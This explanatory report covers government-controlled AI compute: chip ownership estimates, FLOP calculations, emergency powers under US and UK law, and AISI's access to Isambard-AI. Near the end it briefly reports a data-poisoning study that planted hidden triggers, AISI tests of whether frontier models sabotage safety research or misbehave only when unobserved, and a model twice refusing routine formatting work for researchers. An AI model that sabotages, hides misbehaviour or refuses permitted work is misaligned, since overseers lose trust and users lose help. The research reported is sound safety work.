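# Government-controlled compute for independent AI evaluation and emergency safety work

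## What compute is and who owns it

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. It is government-controlled if a government can direct its use in practice, because the government owns the machines, allocates time on them, has a contract for them or can issue a legal order to whoever runs them. Private companies own most of the world's supply. Governments own or fund a smaller part, including Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer, and some of the machines behind the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that gives researchers time on public and donated computers.

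Government-controlled computers might do two jobs. The first is to test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, without depending on the companies that make them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models for the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, is its American counterpart. The second is to keep safety research going in an emergency. Some proposals to pace or pause AI would have companies stop training frontier models for a time, and safety research would need to continue during that freeze. Whether government-controlled computers can do either job depends partly on how many chips are available, how fast they are, and how long they can be used.

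### Chips, weights and FLOP

An AI chip is a processor that performs many simple calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, is the usual standard of comparison. Each chip has its own fast memory, and when a model is too big for one chip's memory, engineers have to split it across several chips.

That memory mostly holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Training is the long computation that sets the weights, and inference is running the finished model to get outputs. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run and modify the model. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use. For most frontier models, outsiders have only API access, which means they send requests over the network to a model running on the developer's or a cloud company's chips and receive its outputs. Testers with only API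 access need hardly any compute of their own, but they cannot inspect the model's internals.

One FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as multiplying two numbers, and FLOP/s is how many of these a machine performs each second. The total work that a group of chips can do follows from four quantities:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × share of peak achieved × seconds

Take 10,000 H100s running for 100 days. In a 16-bit number format, which is common in training, an H100 has a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that, since they spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is

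10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

With half the chips, the same work takes 200 days. The share of peak is the least certain of the four terms. Manufacturers publish peak speeds, but the share achieved depends on the model, the software and the network between the chips. A fall from 40% to 20% doubles the time needed, just as losing half the chips would. The formula does not include memory. If the chips together cannot hold a model's weights, running them for more days does not help.

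Peak speed also depends on how many bits each number takes up. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) lists the H100's peak with 8-bit numbers as 1,979 teraFLOP/s, or about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The peak with 16-bit numbers is about half that, so using the 8-bit speed to estimate the compute used in 16-bit training gives about twice the true answer. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that collects data on AI, and most public figures on who has compute come from it.)

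Owners use many kinds of chips, so Epoch AI expresses their combined compute in H100-equivalents, or H100e. It divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them equal about 2.3 million H100e. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy in *AI Chip Sales* because it is based on specifications rather than measured performance. The unit also leaves out memory, so two machines with the same H100e can differ in the size of model they can hold.

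### Who owns the chips

In 2019 the world's leading AI supercomputer was Summit, a US government machine at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with 27,648 Nvidia chips. By March 2025 the leader was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI had built with 200,000 chips. Its hardware cost about $7 billion, and it was more than 50 times as fast as Summit.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used company announcements, web searches and the Top500 list of supercomputers to compile data on about 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They included a system if it was on a single campus, had chips suited to AI training, and, when it first ran, reached at least 1% of the speed of the fastest AI supercomputer at the time. Companies owned about 40% of the total computing power in 2019 and 80% in 2025, while the share owned by governments and universities fell below 20%.

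Public machines also grew over those years, but more slowly. The speed of the leading company systems rose 2.7-fold a year, against 1.9-fold for the leading public ones. For total installed capacity, Epoch AI puts growth at 2.7-fold a year in the private sector and 1.8-fold in the public sector, which widens the ratio of private to public compute by half every year. The ratio was four to one in early 2025. If both sectors' capacity has kept growing at those rates, extrapolation gives a ratio of about eight to one by the end of 2026, when the public share would be around 11%.

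The dataset misses most of the world's AI compute, so the reliability of these shares depends on what is missing. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covers 10–20% of existing capacity, but they think the overall distribution is broadly representative. It may overstate the public share, because public laboratories tend to announce their machines, while Google, as the paper notes, hardly publicises where it deploys its own chips. As a crude bound, if the dataset included every public machine and everything missing from it were private, a public share of 20% within the dataset would be only 2–4% of the world total. The true share is presumably between that and 20%. The 1% threshold has the opposite effect, since it excludes small university clusters, but those add little computing power.

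Epoch AI's newer estimates start from chip sales instead of known machines. They cover chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, which Epoch divides among owners using Nvidia's remarks about its customers, analysts' estimates and companies' capital spending. By these estimates, five large American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, roughly a quarter of the total, and all Chinese companies together had just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips (Epoch AI, *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026).

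That leaves about 24% for everybody else, including any government machines outside China, CoreWeave and dozens of other specialist cloud companies, xAI, and every business that buys its own chips. Epoch AI has no separate category for governments. It puts the US national laboratories under "Other", which is what remains after it assigns chips to the owners it tracks, so mistakes about the large owners also affect "Other". In April 2026, Epoch AI found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from "Other", which had inflated both that category and the world total by about 1 million H100e.

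Around 15% of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 were for "sovereign AI", its term for compute that governments outside the United States support or facilitate in the national interest. Epoch AI finds that companies, rather than governments, appear to own most of this compute.

### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading frontier developers, own almost none of the chips they use. They rent them, mainly from the large cloud companies that dominate chip ownership. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates, separately from ownership, how much compute each of five developers had available for research, training and inference in December 2025.

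Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were running if installation lags sales by three months, and about 12 million if it lags by six. To show each estimate as a share of the world total, the last column below divides its median by 16 million.

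| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100e, median) | 90% range | Share of running compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

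OpenAI's share comes out at 11%, or nearly 15% assuming the longer lag. The five together used about 38% of running compute, or about half assuming the longer lag. Much of the rest went to uses such as recommending posts and advertisements, running open-weight models, and working on biology and robotics.

The OpenAI estimate is fairly reliable. OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power at the end of 2025, which Epoch converted into a number of chips. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave nearly the same answer, 1.64 million H100e. The Anthropic estimate relies on a memo that OpenAI, a rival, wrote for its investors, and Epoch widened its range to allow for that. For Google DeepMind and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute goes to frontier AI, so their ranges are wide.

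These figures are for December 2025, and the stock has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 puts the growth of world computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. At that rate, the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would become about 50 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPUs totalling 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's estimated compute nine months earlier. SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis was the largest AI data centre in late November 2026, with 1.475 million H100e by Epoch AI's count. That is around seven times what Colossus had when it was the largest in March 2025.

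The leading developers have probably taken a larger share of this bigger total. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, and each dollar tends to buy more computing power as chips improve. OpenAI's share in late 2026 is therefore more likely to be above 11% than below it.

### Why the figures do not combine

The public share of nearly 20% in one of these datasets almost certainly does not apply to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025. If it did, governments and universities would have owned almost 4 million H100e, putting them close behind Google. But the ownership estimates leave only 24%, or 4.8 million H100e, for everyone outside the five American giants and China. Public machines would have taken up most of that, leaving very little for CoreWeave, xAI and all the other private owners.

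The 20% and the 20 million can't be combined because they measure different things. The 20% is a share of known supercomputers above a size threshold in early 2025, from a sample that covers at most a fifth of world capacity. The 20 million is an estimate of nearly all the AI chips sold by the end of that year, including many in facilities that aren't on any public list. Some of those chips were not yet installed, whereas the 20% covers machines already in operation.

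The datasets also use different number formats, which particularly affects public machines. Pilz and colleagues measured their main speed trends in 16-bit operations, while H100e is based on 8-bit operations. For older chips with no 8-bit mode, Epoch divides the chip's 16-bit speed by the H100's 8-bit speed, so the chip counts for half as much in H100e as it would in a straight 16-bit comparison. A public supercomputer with older chips can therefore look much smaller in H100e than in Pilz and colleagues' dataset.

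One also cannot add owners' shares to users' shares, because a chip that Microsoft owns and OpenAI rents counts in both the 71% and OpenAI's 11%. The overlap changes as companies sign new contracts. By May 2026, for example, xAI had agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100e, to Anthropic, which changed its user but not its owner.

Epoch's site-by-site survey of data centres might one day show how much compute governments have. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the survey covered an estimated 44% of global AI compute in September 2026, but it concentrates on the largest sites, which belong to companies. For now, measuring governments' compute means deciding which machines they control and then counting those machines one at a time.

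## What counts as government control of compute

A government can pay for compute without controlling it. Public compute is compute that government money makes available to chosen users, whoever owns the machines. *Computing Commons* (Davies and Vipra, 2025), a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, defines it in much the same way. Its definition covers both a national laboratory's supercomputer and a voucher that a start-up spends with a commercial cloud company. In an emergency, a minister could probably redirect the laboratory's supercomputer, but cancelling the voucher would not give her control of the cloud company's machines.

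A government can also control compute that no government paid for, by issuing a legal order to a private company. So public compute and government-controlled compute overlap, but neither contains the other.

### How two studies sort public compute

Davies and Vipra interviewed more than 20 policymakers and experts and sorted public compute into four types by what governments provide: large general-purpose machines, machines built for AI, networks of smaller facilities, and subsidies for buying time from commercial providers. In the Vanderbilt University study *The Global Rise of Public AI*, Sitaraman and Parek (2025) instead looked at how the state deals with companies and universities. The state may contract the work out to companies, fund a network of universities and research institutes, act through companies it has a stake in, or build and run the service itself.

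The two studies classify NAIRR, the American research programme, differently. Davies and Vipra list it as direct provision of AI machines, alongside its British counterpart. Sitaraman and Parek treat it as a leading example of outsourcing, because its resources are mostly donations from companies. Davies and Vipra's own figures support the outsourcing label. The pilot combined $30 million of federal money with $80 million in private contributions, so companies supplied nearly three-quarters of it. An official who needed the chips at short notice would notice the difference, even though a researcher with time on NAIRR might not.

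Sitaraman and Parek's category of state-linked companies also includes some that a definition based on funding can miss. They find that governments or ruling families in China and the United Arab Emirates hold stakes in AI companies and influence what those companies do. Such a government may be able to direct a company's chips without owning them or invoking any emergency law.

Davies and Vipra's second list covers delivery models, from state-owned machines through independent public bodies and partnerships to vouchers. This list is closer to a scale of control, and they warn that the hybrids most governments choose risk "relinquishing public control". But neither study was designed to assess how quickly a government could take over a machine, or whether an AI company could watch the tests running on it.

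### Five arrangements and three questions

Governments get compute in five main ways: they own a machine, hold a share of time on a machine others run, accept donated time, rent cloud capacity, or legally compel private owners to provide it. The answers to three questions show how much control each arrangement gives.

Government control of compute depends on who can clear other users off the machine and how fast, which matters most in an emergency because busy supercomputers have queues. It also depends on who can see what is being run, since a developer that learns how a government tests its models could train the next model to pass. Finally, it depends on who can withdraw the capacity, because someone who can take the chips away has influence over the work even if they never do so. The table shows the usual arrangements, which a particular contract may change.

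| Arrangement | Who can clear other users off | Who can see what is running | Who can withdraw the capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The state owns the machine | The government, as fast as the operator can stop jobs | The operator's staff | The government, or the legislature that funds it |
| The state holds a share of time | The government within its share; elsewhere, only with the partners' consent | The operator's staff | The partners, when the agreement ends |
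| Companies donate time | The donor | The donor, at least in outline | The donor, when its pledge ends or sooner |
| The state rents capacity | The government within what it rents; the provider for anything more | The provider, at least in outline | The provider, when the contract ends |
| The state compels owners | The owner, on the government's order | The owner, unless the order provides otherwise | A court, or a legislature that lets the power lapse |

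"In outline" means that a cloud company knows which customer is using how many chips and for how long, because it has to bill for them. Whether its staff could also read the customer's data depends on encryption and on who holds the keys. Even without reading the data, the cloud company could easily infer that the government is testing a new model if government use jumps in the week after a developer hands the model over.

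A government has the most control over compute it owns, though it may have promised the time to others. Japan's ABCI, a publicly funded and run AI system, is open to commercial users as well as public researchers. Clearing other users off the system would interrupt companies that had planned around their allocations.

EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, is an example of shared time. The EU and the member states split the funding equally. Davies and Vipra report that the programme reserves half the resources for EU-based researchers and lets member states control the rest. A national government could redirect the time it controls to safety work, but it would need other parties' agreement to use the whole machine. That may be a problem for a very large model, because half the time on a machine is useful only if the schedule gives the government enough chips at once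 to hold the model's weights.

India rents compute through its IndiaAI programme, which obtained access to more than 18,000 AI chips from ten companies. The companies keep ownership and offer the chips at a discount for an initial 36 months. During that period the government has a contractual claim on a known quantity of compute. Afterwards it has to negotiate again, possibly when demand for the chips is high.

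### Machines with mixed owners and operators

Many public machines combine several of these arrangements. New York State pays for Empire AI, a computing centre at the University at Buffalo, but leaves technical decisions to scientists at partner universities. Similarly, the British government funds Isambard-AI and the University of Bristol runs it. A government in this position has more influence over the machine's future budget than over which jobs it runs on a given day. If the funding agreement includes a right to priority in an emergency, the university has to clear the machine when officials ask. Without that right, officials depend on the university's cooperation, which might well come quickly but is not guaranteed.

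A state-funded university machine can be good for independent evaluation even if it is a doubtful emergency reserve. The university's system administrators can see what is running, but they don't work for the company whose model is under test.

NAIRR's federal supercomputers count as government-owned machines, but its cloud credits count as donations. Officials can choose which researchers receive the credits, but they cannot use them to displace a cloud company's paying customers or oblige a donor to renew. The donors also have interests in the results. Sitaraman and Parek note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave model access and development tools, so a researcher who used them to test those companies' models would depend on the companies' goodwill. Cloud companies also have an interest, though a less direct one, because they rent frontier developers most of their chips.

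Government laboratories have also begun to share machines with chip makers. In October 2025 the US Department of Energy and AMD announced Lux, an AI supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The department hosts the machine, AMD and its partners supply the equipment and capital, and they share the computing time. Hosting the machine gives the government control of the building, the power and the network connection, but does not automatically entitle it to the companies' share of the time. AMD also sells chips to OpenAI, so it is not a disinterested partner for testing OpenAI's models.

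A careful count of government-controlled compute would include only the part of each machine that the government can direct under existing agreements, which excludes NAIRR's donated credits and partners' shares of joint machines. To use any more compute, the government would need the consent of those who control it or would have to compel them to provide it.

### What the Defense Production Act allows

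The main American law for directing private industry is the Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA). Title I lets the president require companies to accept federal contracts and put them ahead of other work when he considers this necessary or appropriate for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Title I also lets him allocate scarce materials and services, as Schadlow explains in *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*. Title III authorizes loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production.

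Presidents have used both parts. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the first Trump and Biden administrations prioritized vaccine-related contracts and paid producers of medical supplies. Berg and Ho's Epoch AI essay *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025) counts more than 100 uses of the Act in the pandemic. More recent uses have relied heavily on Title III, including support for mineral production in 2025 and energy in April 2026. The law firm Foley & Lardner pointed out that the April decisions did not directly require companies to do anything. In October, Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported that the latest money would go to a pipeline carrying natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

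President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI used the Act to require developers to report their largest training runs and computing clusters to the government. The order gave officials some information about private compute but no right to use it. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which was refusing to let the Pentagon use its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In the commentary *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) argued that whether the Act allows this depends on exactly what the government demands, and that the statute's ambiguities help and hurt both sides.

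The same approach is useful for data-centre time. Suppose a federal agency orders 90 days' use of 50,000 chips from a company that already rents out such chips, and the president gives the contract priority. Title I probably covers this order, because the company already sells computing time and the government would pay for it but be served first. Section 707 of the Act would protect the company from damages claims by customers it displaced to comply. No court has settled the point for AI compute, so this is an interpretation of the statute.

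Rationing chips across the industry would be harder. The president would have to find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs without significantly disrupting the civilian market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions on Title I generally, but the Act applies them to attempts "to control the general distribution of any material in the marketplace", which would cover rationing but not necessarily a single priority contract. The word "material" also might not cover computing time, which is more naturally a service.

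Demands for a company's weights, for a version of a model that it does not sell, or for government staff to operate its data centre are even more doubtful, because they go beyond giving a customer's orders priority. The DPA once let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. A president who wanted to take over a data centre outright would therefore need authority from another statute.

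The DPA's remaining powers are also temporary. The Act lapsed in October and November 2025, and Congress later extended it to 30 September 2026. The draft text of a stopgap bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), would move the date to 11 December. The president signed the stopgap on 2 September, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). If the final text kept the draft's date, most of the Act's powers will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts again. An emergency plan that relies on the DPA could fail if the emergency came while those powers had lapsed.

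A bill in the House of Representatives would extend the Act to 2031 but narrow Title I. The president could use its priority powers only to address a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April 2026, but as of mid-August it had no companion bill in the Senate. Under the bill, a president who wanted data-centre time for AI safety work would probably have to declare a national emergency first.

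*Creating a Public Cloud through the Defense Production Act* (Dodge, 2024) proposes using the Act to create a lasting public cloud. Unlike a priority order, such a cloud would give the government computing capacity before a crisis, but it remains a proposal.

Governments can also affect data centres through their powers over electricity. Combs (2026) reported in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* that a US emergency order in October 2026 authorised a power distributor to switch large customers to back-up supplies if necessary. An order of this kind can make a data centre draw less from the grid, but it does not let government researchers run jobs on the data centre's chips.

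### What British ministers could order

Britain's broadest emergency law is the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. Part 2 lets the government make emergency regulations when an event threatens serious damage to human welfare, the environment or national security. These regulations can provide for requisitioning property, with or without compensation, which on paper goes further than the DPA. A data centre in Britain is property, so ministers could in principle take it over instead of waiting for capacity as a customer.

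But ministers can use Part 2 only when the need is urgent and existing law is insufficient or too slow. Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days of receiving them. They lapse after 30 days, though ministers can make new ones, so a 100-day research programme on requisitioned chips would need four consecutive sets. The government did not use Part 2 even for COVID-19, relying instead on public health law and a new Act of Parliament.

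How it would apply to AI is conjecture. An AI-driven attack on hospitals or the power grid would fit the definition of an emergency fairly easily. A freeze agreed as a precaution fits less clearly, because ministers would have to show that serious damage was threatened and that they needed these particular chips to prevent or limit it. British regulations also cannot requisition machines abroad, even if a British company is renting them.

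The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would bring large data centres under network security rules. It would also let ministers give operators directions, for example to secure their systems, when a threat to those systems endangers national security. The bill was not designed to transfer computing time to the state.

### How much compute compulsion could reach

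Epoch AI's essay on an "AI Manhattan Project" gives a rough idea of how much private compute the US government could bring under its control. Berg and Ho imagined the government pooling private AI resources and spending as large a share of national income as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme did at its peak. At Apollo's share, it would spend about $244 billion a year. They estimated in July 2025 that such a project could have about 27 million H100e by the end of 2027, enough for a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

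The earlier formula gives nearly the same answer. At the 8-bit speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, with 40% of peak achieved over 100 days, the total is

27,000,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

At 16-bit speed it would be about half that. Either figure is hundreds of times the compute used in the largest training run Berg and Ho knew of, around 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Much of that increase comes from buying new chips over several years, which an emergency order cannot speed up much. Pooling existing chips adds less. Berg and Ho estimated that pooling alone would give a national project four to five times the compute of the largest existing project. Similarly, in December 2025 the five leading developers together used about 6.1 million H100e, three and a half times as much as OpenAI alone.

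The 27 million figure now looks low as a forecast for late 2027. The five largest American owners already had about 14 million H100e at the end of 2025. If their holdings have since grown as fast as the world total, they passed 27 million in the second half of 2026. The comparison is rough because some of those chips are outside the United States and Berg and Ho excluded Google's own chips from their calculation.

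Berg and Ho estimated what would be physically possible with ample money and political support, but they did not try to show that a president could lawfully pool the chips. In a note, they say the DPA can be used to requisition resources for generating energy, which seems to conflict with the expiry of its requisition power in 1953. They also suggest using the Act to prioritize orders for power equipment, which is much closer to what Title I allows.

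Emergency safety work might need only a small part of this stock. One per cent of the 27 million H100e is 270,000, close to the whole of xAI's Colossus 1. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) calculated that NAIRR, the government's own research programme, had roughly 5,000 H100s in total in 2025, so 1% of the private stock would be more than 50 times as much. A priority order for that 1% would be far easier to defend in court than pooling the whole industry's compute.

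## Isambard-AI and Europe's public supercomputers

Isambard-AI is Britain's largest public source of AI compute, and AISI has been promised priority access to it. Its 5,448 AI chips provide about 0.3% as much compute as OpenAI had in December 2025.

### The machine in Bristol

The chips are Nvidia GH200 "superchips", which each combine an ordinary processor with an H100, so Isambard-AI counts as roughly 5,448 H100e. Each node has four superchips and, according to the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer*, about 864 gigabytes of memory.

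That figure combines two kinds of memory. The design paper, *Isambard-AI* (McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods, 2024), lists 384 gigabytes of fast memory per node, or 96 per chip. The rest is slower memory attached to the ordinary processors. The H100s can also use it, so a model too large for the fast memory still runs, but more slowly. The whole machine has about 523 terabytes of fast memory.

The site's electricity supply determined the size of Isambard-AI. In July 2023 the university proposed 3,000 chips, and the government then asked for as many as the 5-megawatt supply could support. OpenAI's data centres had 380 times as much power at the end of 2025. In early 2024 a manager at HPE, the manufacturer, told O'Malley for *Take back CTRL* that three or four such units side by side could hold 20,000 to 25,000 chips. O'Malley saw power and money as the only real limits.

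The University of Bristol's *UK's most powerful supercomputer launches in Bristol* puts the cost of Isambard-AI at £225 million. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues expected the total, including electricity and staff, to be more than £300 million over five or six years. If every chip ran all the time, the machine would supply about 48 million chip-hours a year, at a little over £1 each.

Isambard-AI opened on 17 July 2025, 23 months after officials first called the university about it. The original plan was to have the full system in production by the end of 2024, but 23 months is still faster than the three to five years that the university says supercomputers of this size usually take. A government that ordered a new machine at the start of a freeze would probably not have it before the freeze ended.

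### Why 21 exaflops overstates the training speed

The university and the government both give the machine's speed as 21 "AI exaflops", or 21 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. That is about 3.9 petaFLOP/s (3.9 × 10¹⁵ operations a second) per chip, nearly twice the H100's 8-bit peak of about 2 petaFLOP/s.

The difference comes from a feature called structured sparsity. If two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, the chip can skip half the multiplications, so Nvidia advertises double the peak speed. Engineers can prune some finished models to fit this pattern, but developers rarely train models that way. Without sparsity, Isambard-AI's 8-bit peak is about 10.8 exaFLOP/s, and its peak for 16-bit training is half that.

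Real training runs fall well short of the peak. *Deep Ignorance* and *Apertus*, two papers from 2025, report enough detail to show by how much. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) records an average of 558 teraFLOP/s per chip on H100s, 56% of the 16-bit peak. *Apertus* (2025) describes the training of an open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters on GH200s, the same superchips as Isambard-AI's. The main run took 6.74 × 10²⁴ FLOP and about 6 million chip-hours, so each chip averaged

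6.74 × 10²⁴ ÷ (6,000,000 × 3,600) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s,

or 0.31 petaFLOP/s. The table scales each speed up to 5,448 chips.

| Measure | Per chip (petaFLOP/s) | 5,448 chips (exaFLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Headline: 8-bit peak with sparsity | 3.9 | 21 |
| 8-bit peak without sparsity | 1.98 | 10.8 |
| 16-bit peak without sparsity | 0.99 | 5.4 |
| Achieved in *Deep Ignorance* | 0.56 | 3.0 |
| Achieved in *Apertus*, main run | 0.31 | 1.7 |

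The last two rows are illustrations, because neither team used Isambard-AI. The *Apertus* figure is probably the better guide to a large job, since that team trained across thousands of superchips and had to coordinate them. It is still somewhat high, because the 6 million hours exclude failures, restarts and early problems. Allowing for overheads, the team estimated that the same training would realistically take 90 days on 4,096 chips, which lowers the average to 0.21 petaFLOP/s. On these figures, Isambard-AI would train at between 5% and 15% of its headline speed.

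Planners who start from peak speeds can badly underestimate how many chips they need. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) assumes that an H100 achieves 55% of its 8-bit peak, and concludes that about 350 H100s could train a national model in 150 days. At the speed of the main *Apertus* run, the same job would need more than 1,200 chips.

Most evaluation involves running trained models, for which the 8-bit peak of 10.8 exaFLOP/s is more relevant because many models work well with 8-bit weights. But the speed of moving data from memory often limits inference, so this figure is an upper limit too.

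### Who gets time on it

Isambard-AI belongs to the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a national programme that also includes a machine at Cambridge. AIRR is free for scientists, public bodies and small companies, according to a ministerial answer reprinted on the website Parallel Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The programme had more than 350 projects by January 2026.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of research, awards time in chip-hours. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes. Gateway projects get up to 10,000 chip-hours over three months, and small companies can apply for up to 20,000 through Rapid Access. Open Access awards range from 50,000 to 1.4 million chip-hours over six or twelve months. The UK government's *AI Research Resource* (2025) listed the Open Access call as closed by August 2026.

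A Gateway award equals less than two hours' use of the whole machine, which is enough for many experiments. One training job in *Deep Ignorance* took 15,632 chip-hours, or five days on 128 chips, and would fit within a Rapid Access award. The largest Open Access award equals almost 11 days' use of the whole machine.

The government's Sovereign AI fund for British start-ups also has a large claim on Isambard-AI's time. The University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund* reports that each company can receive up to 1 million chip-hours. If 48 companies used that much in the same year, nobody else would get any time.

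Emergency work would have to displace these users. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) allows for this in principle. Its rules for allocating AIRR include "Acting fast in times of crisis", with public health threats and "security scenarios" as examples. It does not specify who declares a crisis or how much notice existing users get. According to another answer on Parallel Parliament, users sign access agreements with the host university and the funders, so the terms of those agreements would affect how quickly the university could suspend a project.

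The technical side looks easier. McIntosh-Smith and colleagues planned for long jobs to save their progress periodically so that operators could stop and later restart them. They also planned to let users reserve blocks of chips for fixed dates. If both features worked, operators could clear the machine without losing weeks of other people's research.

### What AISI can use

In November 2023, a UK government press release promised the Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, priority access. By April 2024, slides from *DRI Cybersecurity Workshop* (2024), by the Science and Technology Facilities Council (STFC), part of UKRI, listed the institute as having its own claim on Isambard's capacity, alongside the national allocation schemes and the shares of the University of Bristol and the National Composites Centre, which hosts the machine. The 2025 roadmap promised AISI "dedicated" access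 and said the institute would allocate its capacity according to its own needs.

The public statements describe AISI's access as both "priority" and "dedicated" without explaining how the two terms relate. Priority access puts AISI's jobs at the front of the queue, but they may have to wait for running jobs to finish. Dedicated access implies chips that are always available to AISI, including when a developer hands over a new model at short notice.

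No official source gives AISI's share of Isambard-AI as a percentage, a number of chips or a number of chip-hours. As an arbitrary example, a 10% share would be about 545 chips. That would be enough for many tests on small and medium-sized open-weight models, but not for a large training run.

In June 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) website listed £66 million of funding a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion of compute in AIRR and the "exascale" supercomputing programme. The £1.5 billion is the value of machines that AISI shares with the rest of British science. Isambard-AI accounts for only £225 million of it, and the new national supercomputer in Edinburgh is not due until 2027. The £66 million has to cover all of the institute's costs, including more than 100 technical staff. This funding figure may be out of date, because HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's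 ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a package in October that included protecting the country from AI threats.

There is no public figure for what AISI spends on cloud computing. The £5 million of Amazon cloud credits in a UK government announcement is for outside researchers with grants from AISI's Alignment Project, so it is little help in estimating what the institute spends on its own testing. Even if AISI spent its entire £66 million budget on rented chips at, say, £2 an hour, it would get 33 million chip-hours, about 70% of what Isambard-AI supplies in a year. Its actual cloud spending must be far smaller, so guaranteed access to even a tenth of Isambard-AI could be worth more to AISI than its whole cloud budget.

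AISI has used Isambard-AI for research. Oliver Ilott, a senior government official, described this work, including a data-poisoning study with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, according to *UK Sovereign AI* (Hazell, 2026). Hazell works for the centre that runs the machine. Data poisoning means planting harmful text in a model's training data. The three organisations published such a study in October 2025, which found that about 250 malicious documents could plant a hidden trigger in models of every size tested, up to 13 billion parameters. Researchers cannot do this kind of work through an API because they have to control the training data.

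Some trade blogs call Isambard-AI the institute's main machine for evaluating frontier models, but the paper they cite does not support this. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) does not mention Isambard-AI or name any other hardware. It describes tests of whether Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5 would sabotage safety research when acting as assistants inside an AI company. All four were closed models, which ran on chips that their developers owned or rented.

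AISI also relied on a developer's model to run its tests. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and simulated the results of the tested model's actions. AISI's own computers probably did little more than send requests, store transcripts and analyse results. The team found no confirmed sabotage, but warned that a model might misbehave only when it was confident it would not be caught.

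The paper also shows some practical problems with this dependence. Anthropic let the team read its models' full reasoning but OpenAI did not, so the team knew less about whether GPT-5 had noticed it was being tested. In one comparison they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because of availability problems with the preview. Sonnet 4.5 twice refused to help AISI staff with their own research, once when asked to do the routine job of formatting test descriptions. An open-weight model on Isambard-AI would avoid some of these problems, though it might do the job less well.

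Researchers can also lose access for reasons unrelated to the developer. In June 2026 a US export order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most powerful models, and Anthropic switched them off for all customers until 1 July. Hazell uses the episode to argue for British computers. These would have let researchers keep working with the models they already had, but testing Anthropic's two models would still have required their weights.

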